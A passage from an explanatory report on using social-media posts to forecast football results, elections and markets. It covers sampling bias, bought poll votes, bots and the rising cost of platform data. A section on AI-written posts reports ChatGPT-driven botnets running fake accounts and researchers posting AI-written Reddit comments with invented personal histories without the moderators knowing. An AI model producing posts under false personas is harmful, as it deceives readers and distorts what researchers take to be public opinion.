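| Positive total tone | Up to 5 seconds after an event | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Positive total tone | Up to 60 seconds after an event | 3.0 | 1.7 |

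The regression for the whole match has 4.4 million rows, but all the rows for one team in one match share a result, and the standard errors allow for this. The 3.4-point estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.5 to 6.3 points.

Favourites attract more tweets, and more positive ones, so tone might only have reflected an error in how the market prices favourites. To check this, Brown and colleagues compared seconds when the tone was positive with other seconds at almost the same price. The difference was still 2.8 points.

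### One tweet or the whole crowd

To test whether individual tweets were as informative as the total, Brown and colleagues picked one tweet at random from each second in which a team had more than one. A positive random tweet was associated with an extra 1.9 points, a little over half the effect of a positive total tone. They took this difference as evidence for the wisdom of crowds. People tweeting in the same second could hardly have copied one another, because nobody can read a tweet and post a reply that quickly.

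The test doesn't show what kind of error the averaging removed. Supporters may each have seen part of the truth about the match. But the word list also misreads many tweets, such as the sarcastic one about Steven Gerrard, and adding up several scores reduces the effect of any one misreading. A random tweet would then be a weaker predictor than total tone even if every supporter had the same opinion. The two estimates also differ by only about 1.5 points, which is no more than the standard error of the estimate for total tone.

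### Interpreting goals, not foreseeing them

Tweets could beat the price by reporting a goal before the market reacts. Betfair suspends betting after goals, penalty awards and red cards, so Brown and colleagues could time these events from the prices. They counted an event as good for a team if that team's implied probability of winning was higher when betting resumed.

Tweets gave no warning of good events. The chance of a good event in the next 60 seconds was 0.73 per cent when the tone of tweets was not positive and 0.61 per cent when it was. The pattern was the same over the next 5 seconds, a window that would have caught tweets reporting a goal before Betfair suspended betting. Bettors and bookmakers do no better at anticipating goals. *Do Betting Markets Sense a Goal Coming?* (Winkelmann and Deutscher, 2025) covers a season of German Bundesliga matches, in which neither the odds nor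 the stakes moved significantly towards the scoring team just before the first goal.

The tweets were most informative just after an event. In the first 5 seconds after betting resumed, teams whose tweets were positive in tone won 8.1 percentage points more often than others at the same price. The gap was 9.6 points after good events and 7.3 points after bad ones. Prices had apparently risen too little for some teams that had just scored, and fallen too far for some that had just conceded but whose supporters were still cheerful. Brown and colleagues conclude that tweets help people to interpret news. This is plausible, since supporters who have watched the whole match may know whether a goal reflects the run of play.

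Betfair's delay in accepting bets may explain part of the effect. The exchange holds every new bet for 5 to 9 seconds. The Gambling Commission's *In-play or in-running betting* (2016) explains that people in the stadium see a goal before those watching a broadcast. The delay protects customers who find out later. Bettors can cancel old offers immediately but can't replace them until the delay has passed. The first prices after a goal may therefore be wrong because the exchange hasn't accepted new bets yet, even if bettors have understood what the goal means for the match.

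The delay also makes the 8.1-point effect hard to exploit. Brown and colleagues allowed one second to collect and score the tweets, so a bet would reach the market 6 to 10 seconds after the tweets were sent. By about 10 seconds, the price already reflected much of the information in tweets sent after an event.

At other times the effect hardly faded. Positive tone was worth 3.38 points after allowing for the delay, almost the same as before, and the effect showed little sign of decline after a full minute. Brown and colleagues infer that some information on Twitter reaches prices slowly. But such a persistent effect could also come from lasting differences between clubs. Popular clubs have tweets in more seconds, and so more seconds with positive tone. If those clubs did better than bettors expected in 2013–14, tone would seem to predict results even if the tweets contained no news about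 the match. Liverpool, for example, rose from seventh to second that season, although Manchester United, also very popular, fell from first to seventh. Comparing each club's tone with its own usual level would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the regressions do not do this.

### A profit on 903,821 bets

Brown and colleagues also simulated betting the same amount on a team in every second when the tone of tweets about it was positive. They used the best back price available after the delay and deducted Betfair's commission of 2 to 5 per cent of winnings. The table shows the average return per bet.

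| Bet on | Number of bets | No commission | 5% commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every team, every second | 4,447,057 | −2.50% | −5.41% |
| Teams with at least one tweet | 1,970,960 | 0.74% | −2.02% |
| Teams with positive tone | 903,821 | 4.91% | 2.28% |

The 7.7-point gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the value of the tweets. Betting on every team includes many bets on hopeless outsiders late in matches, when the spread between back and lay prices can be large compared with their small chance of winning. Positive tone is more common for favourites. A better comparison would be with bets at the same odds on teams for which the tone of the tweets was not positive.

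The profit of 2.28 per cent is also far less certain than the number of bets suggests. The returns had a standard deviation of 187 per cent of the stake, because most bets either lose everything or win a multiple of the stake. If all the bets were independent, the standard error of the average would be

187 / √903,821 = 0.2 percentage points,

and the profit would be beyond doubt. But there were about 2,400 bets per match, and every bet on the same team won or lost together. If each team in each match counted as a single bet, there would be at most 744, and the standard error would be 187 / √744 = 6.9 points. The true figure lies somewhere in between, because a team's odds change during a match even though its bets share one result.

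A more recent simulation gives a better idea of how uncertain such returns are. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, tested statistical models against live Betfair prices in 280 Premier League matches from 2024–25. The models used goals, shots and red cards, but no tweets. The main model made a 1.0 per cent profit on 37,467 bets. Because bets on the same match are related, they resampled whole matches to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95 per cent range ran from −3.8 to 5.9 per cent. A range of similar width around 2.28 per cent would also include zero.

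A profit does not show that a forecast is better than the price. One of the least accurate models that Clegg and colleagues tested made the largest profit, 2.5 per cent with the same method of setting stakes. Their main model's profit became a loss when the two most profitable matches were removed. Brown and colleagues also had only one season of data, and an unusually low number of draws favoured bets on teams to win. Their figures imply that only about 20 per cent of matches were drawn, compared with the usual quarter. This probably also improved the betting results in Schumaker and colleagues' Premier League study, which covered the same season.

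It is also unclear how much money a bettor could have staked. *Convolutional Attention in Betting Exchange Markets* (2025) gives the example of a £15 bet at odds of 4.4 or better. The exchange matches £8 at 4.5 and £2 at 4.4, and the other £5 stays unmatched until someone accepts it. Brown and colleagues assumed that every bet was matched in full at the best price. They acknowledge that a proper test would include the amount available and the effect of each bet on the price.

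Betfair's customers bet £666 million on these matches during play, according to *Using Social Media to Identify Market Inefficiencies* (Brown, Rambaccussing and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study. Staking £10 on each of the 903,821 bets would have required £9 million in total and made about £206,000, if every bet had been filled. Staking £1,000 on each would have required £904 million, more than the £666 million that all customers bet.

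The earlier version also tested tweets from 148 accounts belonging to BBC journalists, some of whom were reporting from the grounds. Betting on the teams they mentioned returned about 2.6 per cent, but on only 1,615 bets. If those returns varied as much as the returns from betting on positive tone, the standard error would be almost 5 percentage points, even with independent bets. The later version leaves the journalists out.

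### Will there be a goal in the next five minutes?

A second large study, *A big data analysis of Twitter data during premier league matches* (2021), found no benefit from tweets. Wunderlich and Memmert used 1,765,379 tweets about 404 matches between February 2019 and March 2020. They divided each match into five-minute intervals and tried to forecast whether either team would score in the next interval.

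They calculated six features from the tweets in each interval: the number of tweets, their average positivity and negativity, and the average number of words, hashtags and emoticons. Some matches had more than 100 times as many tweets as others, so they divided each feature by its value in the hour before kick-off. They then divided the result by the average across all matches at the same stage, because tweets become more frequent and less positive as a match goes on. If a match has twice as many tweets per minute as before kick-off, and the average match at that stage has 2.5 times as many, its score is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

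A logistic regression and a random forest each used these features along with the pre-match odds on the number of goals. The score is the average squared error of the forecast probability, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent every time | 0.2500 |
| Average frequency of goals | 0.1469 |
| Logistic regression, odds and match data | 0.1467 |
| Random forest, odds and match data | 0.1466 |
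| Pre-match odds alone | 0.1465 |

Adding tweets did not improve on odds set before the match. The differences between the last three rows are too small to be meaningful. Even the odds barely beat the average frequency, so there was very little for any method to predict.

Match data other than tweets also did little to improve forecasts made during play. In almost 32,000 matches from ten European leagues, Wunderlich and Memmert found a correlation of just 0.05 between the number of goals in the first and second halves. Knowing the first-half goals hardly improved a second-half forecast based on pre-match odds. Klemp, Wunderlich and Memmert tested 18 performance measures from 50 matches, some of them based on players' positions, and found no significant predictive value (*In-play forecasting in football using event and positional data*, 2021).

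### Why the results differ

Both Twitter studies found that tweets don't help predict goals. They differ on whether tweets are useful at all, but Brown and colleagues forecast which team would win, while Wunderlich and Memmert forecast a goal by either side. Tweets from supporters who can tell that their team is playing better may help forecast the winner but not when either team will score.

Wunderlich and Memmert also collected tweets by match hashtag, such as #ARSMUN for Arsenal against Manchester United, so they couldn't tell the two sets of supporters apart. After a goal, the number of tweets tripled but their overall tone hardly changed, presumably because one side's delight offset the other's dismay. Brown and colleagues assigned tweets to teams, so they could measure the difference in tone between the two sides. They also measured time in seconds, and an effect that mostly disappears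 within 10 seconds of an event would be hard to detect in a five-minute average.

Pre-match odds are a reasonable baseline for forecasting the next goal, because little that happens during a match seems to improve that forecast, but they would be a poor baseline for forecasting the winner. In Winkelmann and Deutscher's data, the team that scored first won 70.6 per cent of the matches that had a goal. Supporters cheer when their team scores, so tweets would easily beat the pre-match odds just by reflecting the score. The live price already includes the score and apparently much else. In tests by Clegg and colleagues, it correctly predicted the eventual result 69.5 per cent of the time, averaged over every minute of play, compared with 68.5 per cent for a model that combined the kick-off prices with goals, shots and red cards.

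## Who posts, who manipulates and who can still collect the data

A forecast from social media depends on who wrote the posts. The people who post are a small, unrepresentative part of the public, the mix of people changes from year to year, and some accounts are fake. Researchers also have far less access to posts than they did when most of the early studies appeared.

### Three layers of selection

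People select themselves into the data by choosing whether to join a platform, whether to post about the subject, and how often to post, with some posting far more than others.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June for *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026). The table shows the percentage of each group who said they ever use X or Reddit.

| Group | X | Reddit |
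|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 25 |
| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 40 |
| Aged 65 and over | 7 | 6 |
| Men | 23 | 27 |
| Women | 14 | 23 |
| College graduates | 22 | 36 |
| High school education or less | 14 | 12 |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 20 | 20 |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 19 | 32 |

X looks almost evenly balanced between the parties, but these figures cover only who has an account, and the people who post about politics can be very different. According to Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022), people aged 50 and over wrote 78 per cent of American adults' political tweets. They made up only 24 per cent of adult users, according to the trade site The Media Leader, so the average older user wrote about 11 times as many political tweets as the average younger one. A researcher who assumed that young people wrote most political tweets, because they are more likely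 to use the site, would adjust for age in the wrong direction.

The third layer is the most uneven. The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts* describes another Pew study of American users. On average, a user in the most active quarter posted 97 times as much as a user in the other three quarters.

The three layers multiply. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and that 20 and 19 per cent of them use X, as in the table. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the Republican users and 20 per cent of the Democratic users post about the election, writing 12 and 8 posts each. The ratio of Republican to Democratic posts is then

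(20 / 19) × (30 / 20) × (12 / 8) = 2.37,

so Republicans write 70 per cent of the posts in an evenly divided country. Counting each person once removes the last factor and reduces the figure to 61 per cent. Post-stratification can correct the rest only as far as age, education and other known characteristics explain it.

### Why more posts don't help

If a method has a fixed bias b, and n people with a true level of support p are otherwise sampled at random, the typical error is

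RMSE = √(b² + p(1 − p) / n).

The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first doesn't. With support at 50 per cent, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| People | No bias | Bias of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

A random sample of 100 people is therefore more accurate than a biased sample of a million.

In August 2024 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022, posted a poll on X that attracted 5 million votes and put Donald Trump ahead of Kamala Harris by 73 per cent to 27, according to *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias* (Dolan, 2024). A random sample of that size would have a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. Trump went on to win about 51 per cent of the votes cast for the two candidates, so the poll was wrong by 22 points, which is about the typical error of a random sample of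 five voters.

### Polls run on Twitter

Any user can attach a poll like Musk's to a post. Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues estimate in *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) that users posted about 130,000 polls naming both Trump and Joe Biden in 2020, which received more than 20 million votes. They read a smaller set and found 1,440 that asked people how they would vote or who they thought would win.

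Trump averaged 58 per cent in these polls, compared with 42 per cent in conventional polls and 47 per cent in the election. Their results also varied far more than those of conventional polls, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with 3. A companion paper, *Analyzing Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024), found a strong lean towards Trump in 2016 as well.

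The people who posted the polls and responded to them help to explain the lean. Men ran 76 per cent of the accounts that posted the polls, and the accounts leaned to the right. Twitter doesn't reveal who votes in a poll, so Scarano and colleagues used the people who retweeted or liked the polls as a substitute for voters. These people were more conservative than the accounts that posted the polls.

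Political posting on the same site leaned heavily the other way. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used a large national survey that asks people how they voted and how often they post. When voters were weighted by how much they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters on Twitter by about 45 percentage points in 2020. Because the bias depended on whether one counted posts or poll votes, a forecaster could not have measured a single "Twitter bias" once and subtracted it.

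Dolan reports that reweighting the Twitter polls by demographics and politics cut their error to as little as 1 or 2 points, although the researchers did this only after both elections.

### Bought votes

Some votes in Twitter polls came from companies that sell them. Scarano and colleagues posted test polls, cast one genuine vote in each and ordered 100 more from online shops. The public totals rose to between 120 and 138, because the shops delivered extra. But the private statistics Twitter showed the poll's author counted only the genuine vote, so Twitter had evidently recognised the bought votes and still included them in the public totals.

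Scarano and colleagues used the gap between a poll's public and private vote totals to look for bought votes in real election polls. They asked 984 people for the private totals of polls they had posted, and 22 replied. The polls from those 22 people had 3,605 public votes but only 1,555 private ones, which makes 57 per cent of the public votes questionable.

That figure is too high as an estimate of fraud. When the researchers ran a poll among their own colleagues, with no bought votes, 33 of the 82 votes were still missing from the private total. If Twitter wrongly excludes 40 per cent of genuine votes, and a share f of all votes is fake, then

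f + 0.40 × (1 − f) = 0.57, so f = 0.28.

About 28 per cent of the votes would then be fake. This estimate is rough, since the sampling error in a test with 82 votes gives a range of about 12 to 39 per cent, and the 22 authors who replied may not be typical. No one knows which candidate the fake votes favoured. If all went to Trump, they could account for his whole lead in these polls, but if they were evenly split, they made his lead look smaller than it was among genuine voters.

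The share of questionable votes was higher before election day than after it, as one would expect if someone was trying to influence the election.

### Bots and coordinated campaigns

Fake accounts distort a count of posts more easily than a count of people. Suppose 1,000 people each post twice about a company, and half of their posts are positive. Someone then sets up 20 automated accounts, or bots, that each post 100 positive messages. The number of posts doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, and the positive share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If the researcher counts each account once, by its usual tone, the positive share rises only to 51 per cent.

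Scarano and colleagues looked for bots with Botometer, a random forest that scores an account on its profile, contacts, timing and language. Accounts that retweeted or liked election polls had higher bot scores than accounts that retweeted or liked random polls of similar size. The share of bots was also higher in the two weeks before the election than in the two weeks after. Foreign accounts, a possible sign of interference, were less common in the election polls than in the random polls.

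When one person checked a sample of the bot labels, about 91 per cent seemed right. This was an easy test, because the checker saw the software's answer first. Even a detector that was 91 per cent accurate would make many mistakes when bots are rare. Among 1,000 accounts with 50 bots, it would catch about 46 bots and wrongly flag about 86 people, so deleting every flagged account would remove almost twice as many people as bots. A comparison between two periods is more trustworthy, as long as the detector makes mistakes at a similar rate in both.

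Bot detectors also miss campaigns run by people. During South Korea's 2012 presidential election, intelligence agents operated Twitter accounts by hand and retweeted one another in support of a candidate. In Mexico, a coordinated campaign disrupted the protest hashtag #YaMeCanse, but Botometer classed only 10 to 14 per cent of the accounts as likely bots. Researchers can instead look for groups of accounts that post the same things at the same time, although genuine supporters also do this when a party asks them to.

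### AI-written posts

Language models make this kind of detection harder because one operator can produce thousands of posts that all differ in wording. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's stock phrases, such as "as an AI language model", which a more careful operator would have filtered out. Software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably separate these accounts from human ones.

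Estimates of how common AI-written posts are depend on the same imperfect software. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a detector to posts from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it classed as AI-written rose from 1.8 to 37.0 per cent on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1 to 39.0 per cent on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent on Reddit. ChatGPT did not exist in January 2022, so the starting figures are probably mostly false alarms. False alarms at that rate cannot explain the increases on Medium and Quora. The increase on Reddit, the only one of the three sites that forecasters often use, is small enough to be uncertain.

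Detectors have less text to analyze in short comments, and people don't reliably notice AI-written ones either. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some using invented personal histories. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

An AI-written post can still be useful to a forecaster, because a supporter who asks a chatbot to tidy up a message still holds the opinion in it. The danger is that one person could use AI to post through a thousand accounts, which even a researcher who counts accounts instead of posts could mistake for a thousand people.

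### The false Associated Press tweet

A single message can also mislead a system that reads posts. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and tweeted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1 per cent within about three minutes, taking about $136 billion off the value of its companies. The index recovered within minutes once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

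Human traders also saw the tweet, so nobody can say how much of the selling came from programs that scan the news. None of the safeguards against bots would have helped, because the account was genuine. It also had millions of followers and was normally reliable, so a system that gives more weight to trusted sources would have weighted this tweet heavily.

Waiting for a second source would have exposed the hoax, but a trader who waits loses most of the advantage of reading posts quickly. A researcher using past data to test whether alarming tweets preceded falls in the next minute would also count the hoax as a success, even though anyone who sold near the bottom lost money.

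### Drift

Even honest posts can lose their predictive value over time. A model learns how posts relate to outcomes in one period, but that relationship changes as users, slang and the platform change, a problem called drift.

X has lost users since Musk bought it. The share of American adults who say they use it fell from 23 per cent in early 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in 2026. Pew Research Center changed its survey methods in 2023, so the comparison with 2021 is less exact than the one between 2025 and 2026. Newer rivals have attracted relatively few people. Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 8 per cent of adults use Threads and 4 per cent use Bluesky.

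The mix of people posting changed much more than the mix of people using the site. Törnberg estimates that the Democrats' 45-point lead among Twitter posts in 2020 had become a small Republican lead by 2024, a swing of about 50 points. X still had slightly more Democratic than Republican users, but the Democrats posted far less. A forecaster who tracked only who used the site would have missed most of the shift. The estimates rely on people's own reports of how often they post, and can't show how much of the change the new owner caused.

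A model that corrects for the partisan lean of posts in one election could be badly wrong in the next. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points in 2020, and to match that result a forecaster might have learned to subtract about 40 points from the Democrats' lead among posts. By 2024 the Republicans led by roughly 5 points among posts. The same correction would have predicted a Republican win of about 45 points, whereas Trump won the popular vote by 1.5.

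People who post about politics also became less typical of the public. Törnberg found that people posted less about politics in 2024 than in 2020, and that posting on X became more concentrated among those with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other.

A platform's own decisions also affect the data. Its ranking algorithm determines which posts people see, and therefore which they answer and share. A change to the algorithm can alter the number of posts about a party even if the party's support stays the same. A new rule can also change how informative posts are. For example, a model fitted before StockTwits allowed longer messages in 2019 would have given sentiment too little weight afterwards.

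Forecasters can deal with gradual drift by refitting their models often. This is practical for shares and to some extent for football, but hardly possible for presidential elections, because the platform may have changed greatly before the next result arrives.

### What the data cost in 2026

Twitter let academics collect large numbers of tweets for free until it closed that programme in 2023. In February 2026, X began charging for each request to its API, the interface programs use to get data, and kept free access only for apps that serve the public (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). The new system replaced flat-rate plans costing $200 and $5,000 (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026).

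X charges $0.005 to read a post and $0.010 to read a user's profile, according to *X API Pay-Per-Use*, a guide by OpenTweet, which sells posting tools. Xpoz (2026) reports that prices for reading were unchanged in October. X limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more must buy an Enterprise plan. The table shows how much the tweets in some well-known studies would cost at these prices and how long they would take to collect under the limit.

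| Study | Tweets | Cost | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| German election, 2009 | 104,003 | $520 | 1 |
| Premier League results | 2 million | $10,000 | 1 |
| Film takings | 2.89 million | $14,450 | 1 |
| Mood and the Dow Jones | 9.85 million | $49,250 | 4 |
| Live football betting | 13.8 million | $69,000 | 5 |
| Tweets and opinion polls | 1 billion | $5 million | 334 |

Methods that need only a few posts from each person are still affordable. Cerina and Duch paid about $200 in X fees for one of their 2024 polls of roughly 1,000 users, or about 20 cents a person. At 2026 prices, 20 to 40 posts and a profile for each of 1,000 users would cost between $110 and $210, plus the cost of examining accounts that the program then rejects. Cerina and Duch gathered three million tweets in 2020, but they say most people could no longer afford a collection that large.

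Reddit also restricted access in 2023. It began charging heavy commercial users $0.24 per 1,000 requests and cut off general access to Pushshift, an archive many academics had used. One request can return up to 100 posts, so Reddit's data costs far less per post than X's, and permission is the greater obstacle. Reddit treats commercial and academic use differently, and its terms forbid training AI models on users' posts without permission, which could rule out fine-tuning a sentiment classifier on them.

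In the European Union, researchers have some legal rights to data under the Digital Services Act. It applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that includes X. Article 40 gives researchers two routes:

- Those who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding can request data that are already public.
- Those whom a national regulator has vetted can also request data that are not public, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

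Both routes are for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to elections, so a study of bots during a campaign should qualify. A study that only tries to forecast the result has a weaker claim, and one that forecasts share prices or football scores has hardly any. A betting company or hedge fund would fail the independence test. Researchers who qualify may still not get the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

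### Replicating the early studies

No one can repeat the early studies exactly, even with enough money to buy the data, because some of it no longer exists. Some of the tweets used in the Dow Jones mood study were already missing when Lachanski and Pav tried to replicate it, and users have had many more years to delete posts since then. Researchers have usually been allowed to share only the ID numbers of tweets, so anyone checking their work must buy the text again and do without the missing tweets.

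The missing tweets are not a random sample, because platforms suspend accounts they identify as bots. A researcher who collects tweets about an old election today will therefore find fewer bots than a forecaster would have seen at the time. This is a form of leakage, because the platform's later decisions have filtered the data.

Some records have become inaccessible even though the posts remain. Scarano and colleagues couldn't ask users who posted polls in 2016 about bought votes, because Twitter had removed the private totals for old posts at the end of 2022. They then couldn't estimate the politics of the users in their largest sample, because the academic programme had closed. Since June 2024, X has also hidden most information about who likes a post, so their analysis of people who liked polls couldn't be repeated for a new election.

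Researchers can still replicate the smaller studies. The tweets needed to repeat the German mention count for a new election would cost a few hundred dollars, and researchers could publish the forecast before the vote. This would test whether the method works now, but a failure would not prove that the original result was luck, because the people posting on X in 2026 are different from those who used Twitter in 2009.
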